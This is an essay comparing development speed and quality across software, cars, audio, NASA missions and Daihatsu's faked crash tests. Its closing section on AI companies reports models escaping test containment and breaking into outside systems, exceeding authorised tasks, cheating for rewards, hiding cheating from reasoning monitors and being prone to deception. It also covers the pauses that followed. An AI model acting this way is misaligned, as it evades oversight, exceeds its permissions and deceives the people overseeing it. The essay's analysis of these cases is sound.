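In this model, extra code makes an hour of review more valuable. A company that adopts AI tools should therefore gain more from faster and better checking than it did before. If so, the shift to automated review at He and colleagues' company was reasonable, provided that the automated reviewers catch important faults. Flat reversal rates are only weak evidence that they do.

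The GitHub data do not include failures, and they cover only public projects. Demirer and colleagues therefore had to judge quality indirectly, using data from four software marketplaces. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any marketplace, and a growing share never reached even a modest audience. Either many of the extra apps were poor or users could not find them, and the data don't show which.

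The AI evidence makes it unlikely that speed alone produced the stability of DORA's elite teams. Output rose at the company He and colleagues studied without a clear improvement in quality, and in DORA's surveys greater use of AI went with more instability. The car surveys could not separate speed from good practices in this way. They also lacked evidence on whether better quality shortens development, which Harter and colleagues' study provides by following maturity, defects and development time across 30 products of one firm. That firm saved time because it had fewer defects to repair, while the AI tools left He and colleagues' company with more code to check.

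## Surveys of speed and quality across industries

Researchers studied Toyota and the fastest software teams partly because they were unusual. Other researchers have surveyed development projects in many industries to find out whether ordinary companies show the same pattern. Most of these researchers ask managers how quickly they developed a product and how well it turned out, then correlate the answers.

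### An average over many studies

In 2013, Cankurtaran, Langerak and Griffin published a meta-analysis of development speed, which combines the results of separate studies into one estimate. It is also a chapter of Cankurtaran's thesis, *Essays On Accelerated Product Development*. Their database covers 52 independent samples, and they analysed an outcome only if at least three studies had measured it. When a study did not report the figures they needed, they tried to get them from its authors.

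They then corrected for small samples, which make correlations erratic, and for imprecise questionnaires, which weaken them. The standard correction for imprecision divides the observed correlation by √(a·b), where a and b are the reliabilities of the two measures. A reliability of 1 means that a measure contains no random error. If both reliabilities are 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.31.

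The corrected correlation between speed and new product success was 0.31. If both follow a bell curve, this means that a project in the faster half has a 60% chance of being in the more successful half, compared with 40% for a project in the slower half. *The Impact of Development Speed on New Product Success* (2013), a smaller meta-analysis of 45 findings, also found a positive link.

Sampling and measurement error accounted for only about 5% of the variation between the studies' results. Differences in method explained part of the rest. The correlation depended on whether a study picked its companies at random, measured speed in absolute or relative terms, and used one question or several. Under some conditions, some correlations were no longer statistically significant.

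Cankurtaran, Langerak and Griffin therefore accept that their results do not rule out the trade-off view. They think speed and performance may go together under some conditions and conflict under others. They advise managers to check their own divisions' records before starting a company-wide programme to shorten development.

Xu, Peterson and colleagues (2011), in *Dissimilar New Product Pace*, repeat a distinction between saving time by giving up something else, such as low costs, and saving time by changing how a company is organised. This could explain some of the disagreement, because surveys that measure only how fast a project went count both as speed, although only the second could move the performance frontier.

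### What the average says about quality

Success in these studies includes sales and profit, and a mediocre product can sell well because it arrived first, so the separate results for each outcome are more relevant here. Speed had a correlation of 0.28 with market outcomes and 0.29 with financial outcomes, close to the overall figure. Faster projects also tended to cost less to develop, which fits the one negative correlation among the operational outcomes, −0.47. The car survey and Scherer's weapons programmes showed a similar pattern, which is compatible with his time-cost curve.

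The abstract of the 2011 conference version of *Consequences of new product development speed* lists technical quality as the only operational outcome without a positive association with speed. This does not show that faster projects had worse products. Speed might have no effect on technical quality, or it might help in some companies and hurt in others. At least one later paper cites the published 2013 article as finding that speed is positively associated with technical quality, so the abstract's result is a weak basis for a claim in either direction.

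Speed was associated with product advantage, which is how much better a product is than its competitors. This outcome is closer to design quality, but it also depends on timing, because an early product may have an advantage only because rivals have not yet responded.

### Which comes first?

Even a strong correlation between speed and quality would not show which causes the other. Cankurtaran and two co-authors write that it is unclear which of speed and success "is the cart, and which is the horse". Fast development may make products succeed, or companies that are good at developing products may also become fast. The three researchers knew of no study that could distinguish between these explanations.

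A common cause could produce the whole correlation between speed and success. If an organisation's capability had a correlation of 0.56 with both speed and success, and neither affected the other, the two would still have a correlation of 0.56², or about 0.31. Senior managers may also give extra engineers to a product that looks promising, which makes it finish sooner, though it would have sold well anyway. And a manager who knows that a product sold well may remember the project as quicker than it was.

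Surveys of what predicts development speed are consistent with the idea that capability contributes to both speed and quality. *Understanding Antecedents of New Product Development Speed* (Chen, Damanpour and Reilly, 2010) combined earlier findings on 17 possible predictors. Characteristics of the development process and the team predicted speed more consistently than the company's strategy or the type of project.

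Sun, Zhao and Yau (2009), in *The relationship between quality management and the speed of new product development*, surveyed 700 manufacturers in 20 countries. Companies that made more use of teamwork, or of a method for turning customers' wishes into specifications, tended to develop products faster. Continuous improvement, which is central to lean production, showed no relationship with speed. Sun and his co-authors conclude that quality management has a positive influence on speed, but the correlation could also arise because well-run companies both adopt more quality tools and develop products faster.

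Practices that seemed to help the Japanese car makers do not help everywhere. *New Product Development: Impact of Project Characteristics and Development Practices on Performance* covers 266 projects in the car, electronics and machinery industries of nine countries. It reports no direct effect on overall performance from overlapping the stages of development or from integrating the team. Overlapping the stages was associated with worse performance in uncertain projects, and integrating the team was associated with better performance in complex ones. An uncertain design changes more often, so overlapping the stages probably causes more rework.

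### Too fast and too slow

Speed might also help quality up to a point and then harm it. Lukas and Menon (2004), in *New product quality*, tested this by sending questionnaires to marketing executives at 600 randomly chosen German makers of industrial goods. They defined quality as how well a product met expectations of workmanship and reliability when it first went on sale, which is close to conformance quality. Besides controls for how each company was organised, their regression included the square of speed:

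Quality = a + b·Speed − c·Speed²

If b and c are both positive, quality rises with speed until speed reaches b/(2c) and then falls. Lukas and Menon found this inverted U, with lower quality in both very fast and very slow projects.

A straight-line correlation can miss such a curve. Suppose five projects have speed scores of 1 to 5 and quality scores of 2, 5, 6, 5 and 2. The correlation is zero, although speed and quality are closely related. If the fastest project is missing from the sample, the correlation rises to 0.75. A manager who relied on that figure and sped a project up from 4 to 5 could see its quality fall from 5 to 2. The 2013 meta-analysis combined straight-line correlations, and Cankurtaran acknowledges that they would not reflect a curve. If technical quality follows an inverted U, samples that include both hurried and slow projects should show an average correlation near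 zero.

Quality may be lower at the two ends of the curve for different reasons. Hurried teams may skip steps. For slow projects, Lukas and Menon suggest that spare time makes teams complacent and less disciplined. But a project may also be slow because the team had to repair a bad design, in which case poor quality caused the delay. In the constructed example of early checking, the first firm takes about 56 weeks whether it checks for 5 weeks or for 15, but with 5 weeks it leaves far more defects to the late stage. Both projects would get the same score on a questionnaire about speed, although one team had been careful and the other had spent its time on rework. The lower quality of slow projects in Germany therefore does not show that a careful team would do better by hurrying.

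Chen, Reilly and Lynn, in *New product development speed* (2012), used survey data on 471 projects to test when the relationship between development speed and product success is curved. Because they measured success, a curve might reflect sales or profit as much as quality. They expected haste to do increasing harm, partly because a team and its customers can absorb only so much new information at a time. The relationship was curved when the technology was new or conditions were changing fast, and straight when these uncertainties were low. But projects for familiar markets showed a curve, while those for new markets did not. So whether a project can be too fast depends partly on the kind of uncertainty it faces.

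### Trade-offs among the most efficient projects

Swink and colleagues (2006), in *Faster, better, cheaper*, tested whether trade-offs appear mainly near the performance frontier. They estimated how far 137 completed projects were from the frontier using data envelopment analysis, which compares each project with the best combinations of results that other projects achieved. They measured lead time, product quality, development cost and product cost.

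The trade-offs were stronger among the highly efficient projects than among the inefficient ones. The efficient projects also fell into three groups with different strengths, and all three did equally well in the market. Both results fit frontier theory. They help explain why surveys of all kinds of projects tend to find that speed and performance go together, since most of those projects are probably well below the frontier.

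Part of the result comes from the method, though. Data envelopment analysis generally rates a project as efficient when no other project, or mixture of projects, does better on everything. If two efficient projects differ, each must be better than the other at something, so they will show a trade-off almost by definition. The test would be more convincing if efficiency were measured separately, for example by how well each team followed good practice.

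### High-end audio

Oliver, Dewberry and Dostaler (2000) modelled *Developing Consumer Electronics Products* on the Harvard car survey but studied makers of expensive amplifiers, CD players and loudspeakers. They interviewed 38 companies, of which 21 supplied detailed data on 31 projects. Average prices were similar in all three regions, between £2,200 and £2,800.

| | Japan | United Kingdom | North America |
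|---|---|---|---|
| Projects (companies) | 4 (3) | 10 (7) | 17 (11) |
| Average lead time in weeks | 84 | 48 | 71 |
| Engineering hours per new part | 106.1 | 19.5 | 41.1 |
| Warranty claims per million products | 716 | 15,419 | 13,969 |
| Products that won an award | 75% | 33% | 41% |
| Actual sales compared with forecast | +22% | +30% | +29% |
| Late changes in requirements, per project | 4.8 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

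Japanese companies were the slowest and used the most engineering hours per part, the opposite of the result for cars. Their products were about 20 times as reliable, judged by warranty claims, and won more awards from the audio press. Sales beat forecasts everywhere, by slightly less in Japan. The margin depends as much on how cautious the forecasts were as on how good the products were.

The Japanese companies used a form of front-loading. They did 37% of their development work before fixing the basic design, compared with about 30% in the West, and they learned a lot from pilot production. Their production settled down within two or three weeks of starting, whereas Western factories took two to three times as long. Early problem-solving seems to have made these products more reliable without making their development fast.

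Oliver and colleagues attribute the extra care partly to Japanese companies making more units of each product. If a design fault costs £5 per unit to fix, preventing it saves £5,000 on 1,000 units and £150,000 on 30,000, so a company that expects to sell 30,000 can justify far more engineering to prevent it. Japanese companies also usually developed and manufactured products in different places, so their engineers could not count on fixing problems on the factory floor. Many Western companies did both on one site and left some problems until production began. A production manager at one British company said that six of every 100 units shipped would come back.

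Some of the Japanese delay had little to do with reliability. Japanese companies sold the same product in many countries and had to reconcile different tastes. Oliver and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the late changes in requirements. British companies were more likely to follow their own taste. One interviewee said his company would make whatever the managing director wanted in his own living room.

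The comparison between Britain and North America also complicates the idea that British companies sacrificed reliability for speed. British projects took about 22 fewer weeks than North American ones, yet their products had only about 10% more warranty claims. British companies also recovered their development costs fastest, earning gross profits of six or seven times those costs in the first six months, compared with about five times elsewhere. But six months may be too short for a reputation for unreliability to reduce sales.

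The companies rated the success of their own projects from 1 to 5, and the regional averages were 4.2, 4.1 and 4.1, despite large differences in lead times and faults. Many of the surveys in the meta-analysis relied on similar self-ratings. If other managers are equally generous, such ratings can hide most of the differences in product reliability.

The Japanese averages come from only four projects at three companies, so they cannot represent the country's audio industry. The Japanese units were also divisions of large corporations, with average sales about 30 times those of the British companies, so the study cannot separate the effects of nationality and size. It still casts doubt on a general Japanese advantage in speed. Long employment, for example, cannot by itself explain the speed of Japanese car makers. The Japanese audio engineers had been with their companies for 13 years on average,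 compared with about 9 in Britain and 7 in North America, yet their projects took longest. Japanese companies in both industries did start production smoothly, which depends on finding faults early but does not require a short lead time.

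## Fast programmes that lost quality: NASA and Daihatsu

A questionnaire about a finished project rarely reveals what a hurried team left out, but people investigating a failure can find out by reading the records and questioning the staff. Official inquiries have done this for two organisations that tried to combine speed with quality. NASA lost a series of cheap, quickly built spacecraft in 1999, and Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary known for developing cars quickly, turned out to have faked safety tests for decades.

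### Faster, better, cheaper

NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, introduced "Faster, Better, Cheaper" in 1992. According to Spear's *NASA FBC Task Final Report*, the approach aimed to shorten development, lower costs and produce more science by flying more missions in less time. Ward's *Faster, Better, Cheaper Revisited* (2010) reports that NASA launched 16 missions this way over the next eight years.

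The early results were good. Mars Global Surveyor, launched in 1996, was still sending back data years later, and Mars Pathfinder landed with a small rover in July 1997. Then NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999, and Mars Polar Lander and the two Deep Space 2 probes it carried in December. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) compares these three failures with three successes.

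| Mission | Outcome | Project manager | Margins in time, money and weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Global Surveyor | Success | Experienced | Adequate |
| Mars Pathfinder | Success | Experienced | Adequate |
| Deep Space 1 | Success | Inexperienced, with help from senior managers | Inadequate until NASA delayed the launch |
| Mars Climate Orbiter | Lost | Inexperienced | Inadequate |
| Mars Polar Lander | Lost | Inexperienced | Inadequate |
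| Deep Space 2 | Lost | Inexperienced | Inadequate |

The Mars '98 project built both the Climate Orbiter and the Polar Lander. Developing the pair cost about $190 million, slightly less than Pathfinder alone, although they carried about three times as much science. The assessment team concluded that NASA had underfunded the project by at least 30%.

NASA could not give Mars '98 more time either, because opportunities to launch to Mars last about a month and come 26 months apart. With the date, the rocket, the science and the budget fixed, only the safety margins and the risk could change. Deep Space 1 was also short of margin, but it was testing new technology and did not have to launch in a particular month. NASA postponed the launch by several months and reduced what the spacecraft had to do, and the mission succeeded.

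The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which ran all six missions, was also overloaded. It had historically flown one to four projects a year and now had 10 to 15 at once, while experienced managers were retiring.

Six missions are a small sample, and the assessors knew which had failed before they judged how well each had been run. Global Surveyor and Pathfinder succeeded with fixed launch dates, so the deadline alone cannot explain the losses. Unlike them, Mars '98 also had too little money, so it is evidence about cutting costs at least as much as about speed.

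### Two losses at Mars

The Climate Orbiter failed because of a mistake in units. It fired small thrusters to slow its flywheels, and software on the ground was supposed to report the force of each firing in metric units. The software used pounds instead, so the navigators underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.45. The firings also happened 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected, and the errors built up over nine months.

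NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) treats such mistakes as normal and examines why nobody caught this one. The navigators had joined the project shortly before launch and had taken no part in testing the ground software or in the main design reviews. For four months they could not use the faulty file because its format was wrong. Within a week of starting to use it, they noticed the numbers looked odd, but they discussed the problem by email instead of filing a formal report. Their group was running three missions, and only one navigator besides the team's leader was working on the Orbiter. The board found no sign that anyone had tested the ground software from end to end.

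The warnings grew stronger as the spacecraft approached Mars. It was meant to pass 226 km above the surface. During the last week the navigators' estimates fell to between 150 and 170 km, and an hour before arrival to 110 km. The spacecraft could not survive below 80 km, and its true altitude was about 57 km. The team discussed an emergency correction but had never finished preparing for one.

The Polar Lander probably crashed because its software registered the jolt of its unfolding legs as a landing and shut down the engines. Engineers ran a test of the whole system that could have revealed the fault, but a design error had left the touchdown sensors wrongly wired, and they did not repeat the test with the wiring corrected. NASA had not equipped the lander to send data during its descent, so nobody can be sure of the cause, and the next mission's team could learn less from the failure.

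JPL's managers thought NASA headquarters would not accept any cost increase, and the laboratory presented the project positively instead of stressing the risks. Headquarters took this as agreement that the plan was workable.

### Successes per dollar

Ward, an air force officer who specialised in buying equipment, defends the programme. He counts ten successes among the 16 missions and points out that NASA achieved them for less than the price of one large traditional mission. He thinks success per dollar is a better measure than success per launch, because money limits how many launches NASA can attempt.

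Ten successes in 16 missions is a rate of 62.5%. A programme that succeeds 95% of the time gives more successes per dollar only if its missions cost less than about 1.5 times as much, and NASA's traditional missions cost far more than that. However, this comparison counts a small probe as equal to a large one that carries many more instruments.

Ward's argument supports cheap missions in general, but not necessarily the further savings on Mars '98. Proper funding would have raised the project's cost from $190 million to between $247 million and $271 million, depending on whether the 30% shortfall is a share of the actual budget or the necessary one. If each spacecraft would then have had the programme's average chance of success, the cheaper pair was equally good value if each had about a 44% to 48% chance. The two losses don't show that their chances were lower, since two independent spacecraft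 with a 45% chance each would both fail about 30% of the time. The real break-even chance was higher, though, because these figures leave out the rockets, which NASA had to pay for either way.

Spear, who had managed Pathfinder, concluded that too much emphasis on cost and schedules had harmed quality, and advised NASA to "slow down some", according to Government Executive's *NASA told to focus on 'better,' not 'faster' and 'cheaper'* (2000). He and the mishap board both wanted to keep the approach. They recommended better staffing, management and technology, according to Nextgov's *Faster, better, cheaper OK* (2000). The assessment team found that NASA had never properly defined the approach, so each project manager had to decide which risks were prudent.

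### Daihatsu's safety tests

Daihatsu makes small cars under its own name and for Toyota, Subaru and Mazda. Its methods once attracted favourable attention. Imada (2013) used the development of Daihatsu's Mira e:S minicar as a case study of innovation in technology, production and business models.

In April 2023, after an internal report, Daihatsu admitted that it had altered door linings for the side-collision tests of four models. It then commissioned an independent committee, which that December reported 174 further irregularities in 25 categories of test, involving 64 models and three engines (Toyota, *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications*, 2023). The oldest dated from 1989, and irregularities became more common from 2014 (Fortune, 2023).

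Japan's transport ministry counted 142 violations among cars certified in Japan, involving all 28 models that Daihatsu was then producing or developing and 18 discontinued ones. Carrier Management (2024) reports that staff had copied results from one side of a car to the other and used timers to set off airbags.

The committee blamed "extreme pressure due to an excessively tight and rigid development schedule", as quoted in eNCA's *Toyota subsidiary to halt shipment of all models over rigged safety tests*. A car must be certified before it goes on sale, and certification comes near the end of development. If earlier work runs late and the launch date can't move, testers have less time. Crash tests also destroy cars, and the AFP reporter Osaki describes pressure to pass the first time to save vehicles in *Toyota subsidiary to halt all shipments over rigged safety tests*.

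The cheating had causes besides schedule pressure. The committee also found that managers lacked expertise in certification and that nobody was likely to detect the cheating. Its chair, Makoto Kaiami, compared conditions to a "black box" in which staff under pressure could not report problems upwards (CarSifu's *Toyota vows reform after affiliate Daihatsu caught in safety scandal*). Unlike Toyota assembly workers, who may stop the line when they see a fault, Daihatsu's testers had no practical way to stop a launch.

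Toyota said that its growing car orders from Daihatsu since 2013 might have been a burden. Kaiami's panel did not hold Toyota responsible, and thought Daihatsu had been trying to meet its own expectations (ARY News' *Daihatsu to halt all vehicle shipments*). The extra orders are consistent with the rise in irregularities from 2014, but investigators may also have found more cases from recent years because newer records are easier to check.

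Daihatsu's sales figures did not reveal the problem. FOURIN's *Daihatsu Motor's 2023 Sales Results of Automobiles in Japan* (2024) reports that the company's sales in Japan rose by 3.3% in 2023, to 594,501 cars, although its market share slipped. An outside researcher who compared lead times and sales would have classed Daihatsu as a successful fast developer.

On 20 December 2023 Daihatsu stopped all shipments, and it then closed its Japanese factories. Some production resumed in mid-February. At the previous year's rate, Daihatsu would have sold roughly 90,000 cars in Japan in those eight or so weeks. The actual loss could be smaller, because dealers had cars in stock, or larger, because the estimate leaves out exports and cars built for other companies.

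When Daihatsu checked the 142 violations, it found that the cars met the standard or matched their stated specifications in 141 of them. In the remaining case, a car's doors might not have unlocked properly after a side collision. Daihatsu and Toyota knew of no accidents connected with the cheating. Most of these cars would apparently have passed honest tests, so the company had risked its whole business to save some time and some test cars. But it could not have known that they would pass without testing them properly.

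In January 2024, the ministry issued a corrective order requiring Daihatsu to fit its development schedules to the staff and test cars it had, and to stop taking time from certification work to make up for delays elsewhere. Daihatsu also had to end a culture that discouraged employees from speaking up, and to report its progress every three months. It got a new president in March. Toyota's president, Koji Sato, said that the company would slow down in the short term to do the job correctly (Toyota Times).

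Short schedules were probably not the only cause, since Toyota later disclosed that it had itself tested seven models by methods that differed from government standards.

### Why prevention gets cut

An economist might object that if early checks saved time, every firm would already use them. The Indian textile firms may have lacked the information, but engineers at NASA and Daihatsu knew what a proper test was. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001), by Nelson Repenning and John Sterman of MIT, uses case studies from several industries to offer another explanation for why firms skip early checks.

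In their model, workers divide their time between producing output and improving the process. When output falls short of a target, managers can ask for more work or for more improvement. Improvement takes time away from production and helps only after a delay. Cutting it frees time at once, and the process deteriorates so slowly that nothing seems wrong at first. Defects appear later, and repairing them takes up more time, so output falls short again and managers cut improvement further.

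A small example with invented numbers shows the timing. A team works 100 hours a week, with 20 on prevention, 20 on repairs and 60 on output. Every month, wear and new faults add 5 hours to the weekly repairs, but each weekly hour of prevention cuts that increase by a quarter of an hour, so 20 hours of prevention keep repairs constant. The table shows what happens if a manager cuts prevention to 10 hours and leaves it there, and if she keeps cutting it to hold output at 70 hours for as long as she can.

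| Month | One cut: repairs | One cut: output | Repeated cuts: prevention | Repeated cuts: repairs | Repeated cuts: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 70 | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 67.5 | 7.5 | 22.5 | 70 |
| 3 | 25 | 65 | 4.4 | 25.6 | 70 |
| 4 | 27.5 | 62.5 | 0.5 | 29.5 | 70 |
| 6 | 32.5 | 57.5 | 0 | 39.4 | 60.6 |
| 9 | 40 | 50 | 0 | 54.4 | 45.6 |

With a single cut, output is higher for four months and lower from the sixth. Over nine months the team produces exactly as much as it would have without the cut, but it ends up spending twice as long on repairs. With repeated cuts, total output after nine months is still about 3% higher than it would have been without them, so a manager promoted at that point has a good record even though the process is deteriorating.

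Reversing a cut in prevention lowers output at first, so anyone judging the reversal by its early results would cancel it. Suppose the manager who made the single cut raises prevention to 30 hours in the ninth month. Output drops immediately from 50 hours to 30, then rises by 2.5 hours a month, taking eight months to get back to 50.

Repenning and Sterman add that managers tend to blame low output on lazy or undisciplined workers, because effort is easier to see than a deteriorating process. When managers apply pressure, output rises for a while, which seems to confirm their view. Workers may also hide their shortcuts, making the real cause even harder for managers to see. People who prevent a crisis go unnoticed, unlike those who rescue a project during one. One of their examples is the chemical company DuPont, which found that it spent more on maintenance than its leading rivals but had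 less reliable plants.

So a practice can save time over a year or two and still disappear from a firm whose managers understand it. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because a firm that kept up its prevention should eventually outcompete the others, as Toyota did, and because the model doesn't show that any particular practice is worth the time it takes. If each hour of prevention in the example removed only a tenth of an hour of repairs, keeping repairs constant would take 50 hours a week.

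### The tipping point

In *Understanding Fire Fighting in New Product Development* (2001), Repenning applied similar reasoning to an organisation that launches a product every year. Each product takes two years to develop. In the first year, engineers do early work such as settling the concept and looking for problems. In the second, they complete the design and test it. When they are short of time, they prioritise the product closer to launch.

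Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the organisation has 100 units of engineering time a year. The product near launch needs 60, plus up to 60 more for rework if nobody did its early work. Early work on the next product needs 30. If f is the share of early work done on one product, the share done on the next is

f(next) = [100 − 60 − 60·(1 − f)] / 30

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. When all the early work gets done, there is no rework and the organisation has 10 units to spare. The tipping point is where f reproduces itself, at two-thirds. Above it, the organisation recovers within a few years. Below it, each product gets less early work than the one before.

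A temporary emergency can therefore do permanent damage. If an urgent extra job takes 15 units in one year, the next product gets 83% of its early work and the one after that gets all of it. If the job takes 25 units, the next product gets 50% of its early work, the second gets 33% and the third gets none, even though the emergency ended in the first year. The organisation then needs 120 units a year to finish each product properly but has only 100, so it must launch late or leave faults in the product.

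A heavier permanent workload moves the tipping point closer. If every product needs 65 units near launch instead of 60, the tipping point rises from 67% to 83%, and the smaller emergency is enough to reach it. Managers who start more projects to keep their engineers fully occupied remove the slack they would need to recover.

JPL's move from a few projects to more than ten fits this pattern, as do Toyota's extra orders to Daihatsu. But the inquiries did not measure how much time staff spent on repairs, or whether repairs were displacing early work. Mars '98 was short of money from the start, which alone would have been enough to reduce its testing. The model plausibly explains how overloaded organisations stay overloaded, but neither case tests it.

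### Better methods and imposed deadlines

A better method shortens a project by removing work, usually rework, whereas a deadline cuts the time available without reducing the work. In the constructed example of early checking, the first firm needs at least 54 weeks, while the second finishes in 50 because it is better at finding errors. If the first firm's managers also set a 50-week deadline, the team would have to leave some errors unrepaired or skip some of the late tests. A survey of lead times would record the two projects as equally fast. Rushed projects like this could be one reason for the inverted U in the German survey, where the fastest projects had lower quality.

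Deadlines can also push a team to find better methods. Pathfinder had a fixed launch date and a tight budget, and its engineers landed it with airbags developed at Sandia, a government laboratory. They had an experienced manager and enough margin to test the idea. Mars '98 had the same kind of deadline without the margin, and its engineers saved time by cutting back on analysis, testing and reviews.

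The difference is clearest when a project runs late. NASA postponed the launch of Deep Space 1, whereas Daihatsu kept to its launch dates and falsified the tests.

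## Safety work and development speed at AI companies

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, repeatedly stopped parts of their work because they doubted they could contain their models. OpenAI also cancelled a release. Early checks are supposed to prevent such late problems, so the delays might show that more safety work beforehand would have made the companies faster.

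The "alignment tax" is the capability, time or money that a developer gives up to make a system safe. Safety work can make a model more or less capable, and it can make development faster or slower. These two effects need to be considered separately, because a training method could improve a model and still delay it by months. Researchers have measured the effect on capability for years, but they have hardly studied the effect on time.

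### Does safety training cost capability?

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3, a model built to continue text, to follow instructions. Contractors wrote good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked the answers it generated. OpenAI trained a second model to predict these rankings and used its predictions as the reward for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error which outputs score well. The contractors preferred answers from the resulting InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

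InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, although mixing some of the original training text back into training greatly reduced the decline. For the largest model, the reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computation used in GPT-3's original training.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that the loss in performance from this training depended on model size. Small models did worse on a wide range of tests. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters answered questions better than before when given no worked examples, and about as well as before when given some.

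The tax reappeared in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang and colleagues started with an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters that gave harmful answers to about 60% of their test questions. Training it on examples that reasoned about safety at length cut this to about 31% but lowered its average accuracy in mathematics and science by about 7 percentage points. Training it instead on examples with a very short thought and a refusal cut harmful answers to under 1% but lowered accuracy by about 31 points.

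Later papers achieved most of the safety gain with a much smaller loss of reasoning ability. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, trained reasoning models on 1,000 carefully chosen examples and reported that safety improved by 40% on average, while reasoning fell by 1.1%. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, changed the training method instead. Ordinary training can alter every number in a weight matrix W. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) replaces W with W + BA and trains only the thin matrices B and A. If W has 5,000 rows and columns and B has 8 columns, LoRA adjusts 80,000 numbers instead of 25 million, so training has less scope to disturb the model's existing abilities. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that models trained this way refused harmful requests about as reliably as fully retrained ones and kept their reasoning ability.

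Much of the tax that Huang and colleagues measured therefore seems to come from their training method. But these experiments mostly tested refusals by fairly small open models. Keeping a far more capable model within its instructions during hours of independent work is a different problem, and the tax could be higher or lower.

### Negative taxes, and whether they count as safety

Some researchers argue that the alignment tax can be negative. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had a model produce many solutions to each mathematics problem and used a second model to pick the best. The chosen solution was right 78% of the time when the second model was trained on human ratings of every step, compared with 72% when it was trained only on whether final answers were correct. The researchers also considered step-by-step ratings safer, because they reward reasoning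 that people endorse. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024), by the software company AE Studio, argues for seeking more such methods because developers would adopt them without being forced to.

Later research has weakened the safety half of that example. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that a model penalised for thinking about cheating could learn to cheat without mentioning it. Training a model on ratings of its reasoning might carry this risk, though using the ratings only to pick among finished solutions does not. Anthropic now tries to avoid training on a model's chain of thought for this reason, and treats doing so by accident as a mistake. A method can still improve capability after researchers have changed their minds about whether it is safe.

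The InstructGPT results raise a similar doubt. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to prioritize helpfulness when ranking answers for training, and to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. Evaluators' preference for the small InstructGPT model over the larger GPT-3 mostly shows that people like a model that does what they ask. A developer interested only in sales would have done the same work. When the researchers explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced more toxic answers than GPT-3 did.

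Safety and usability overlap more for agents that carry out long tasks on their own, because customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch announcement for the company's main model, presents alignment as a reason to delegate more work to it. In a test with very difficult or impossible tasks, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published a few days earlier, gives 56% for Sol in what seems to be the same kind of test. Astra was also much more capable than Sol, but the two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to measure an alignment tax, positive or negative.

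Not every aspect of safety improved. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, misaligned outcomes in one internal test fell from 18.8% with Sol to 3.4% with Astra, but Astra's written reasoning became harder to monitor. Customers are much more likely to notice that an agent ignores their instructions than that its reasoning has become harder for the developer to check, so a safety tax is more likely to persist for work that keeps reasoning easy to monitor.

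### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Later that month, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests in an outside company's environment. The table draws on the companies' own accounts in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The restart date for OpenAI's largest run comes from *Path to Astra*, and the last row comes from The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

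| Company and period | What stopped or was lost | Duration | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Part of a reinforcement-learning run, which engineers discarded | 3 days of training | The model had begun to cheat for rewards |
| Anthropic, April | Changes to the environments used for reinforcement learning | About a month | New environments were arriving faster than staff could vet them |
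| OpenAI, after the July incident | Research use of frontier models with code execution or internet tools | Varied by workload | Containment had failed |
| OpenAI, by mid-August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | 2 weeks | Hardening of research systems and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Longer than the 2-week pause | Stricter safety and security requirements |
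| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk training environments, and tests of models' hacking skills | Several weeks for the environments | Gaps in containment and monitoring |
| OpenAI, until 1 October | Training and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days | A research model had gained limited internet access |

None of these pauses stopped a whole company. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued during OpenAI's August pause. By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed most of its reinforcement learning, but some high-risk environments still needed a manual review or a better monitor. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August but still held back some smaller experiments. After the September pause, OpenAI resumed training without internet access and intends to keep access blocked until it considers its safeguards adequate, according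 to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

In late September OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, being more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its task. OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026), which was 17 to 47 days after the planned release of GPT-6.1, depending on the intended date in October.

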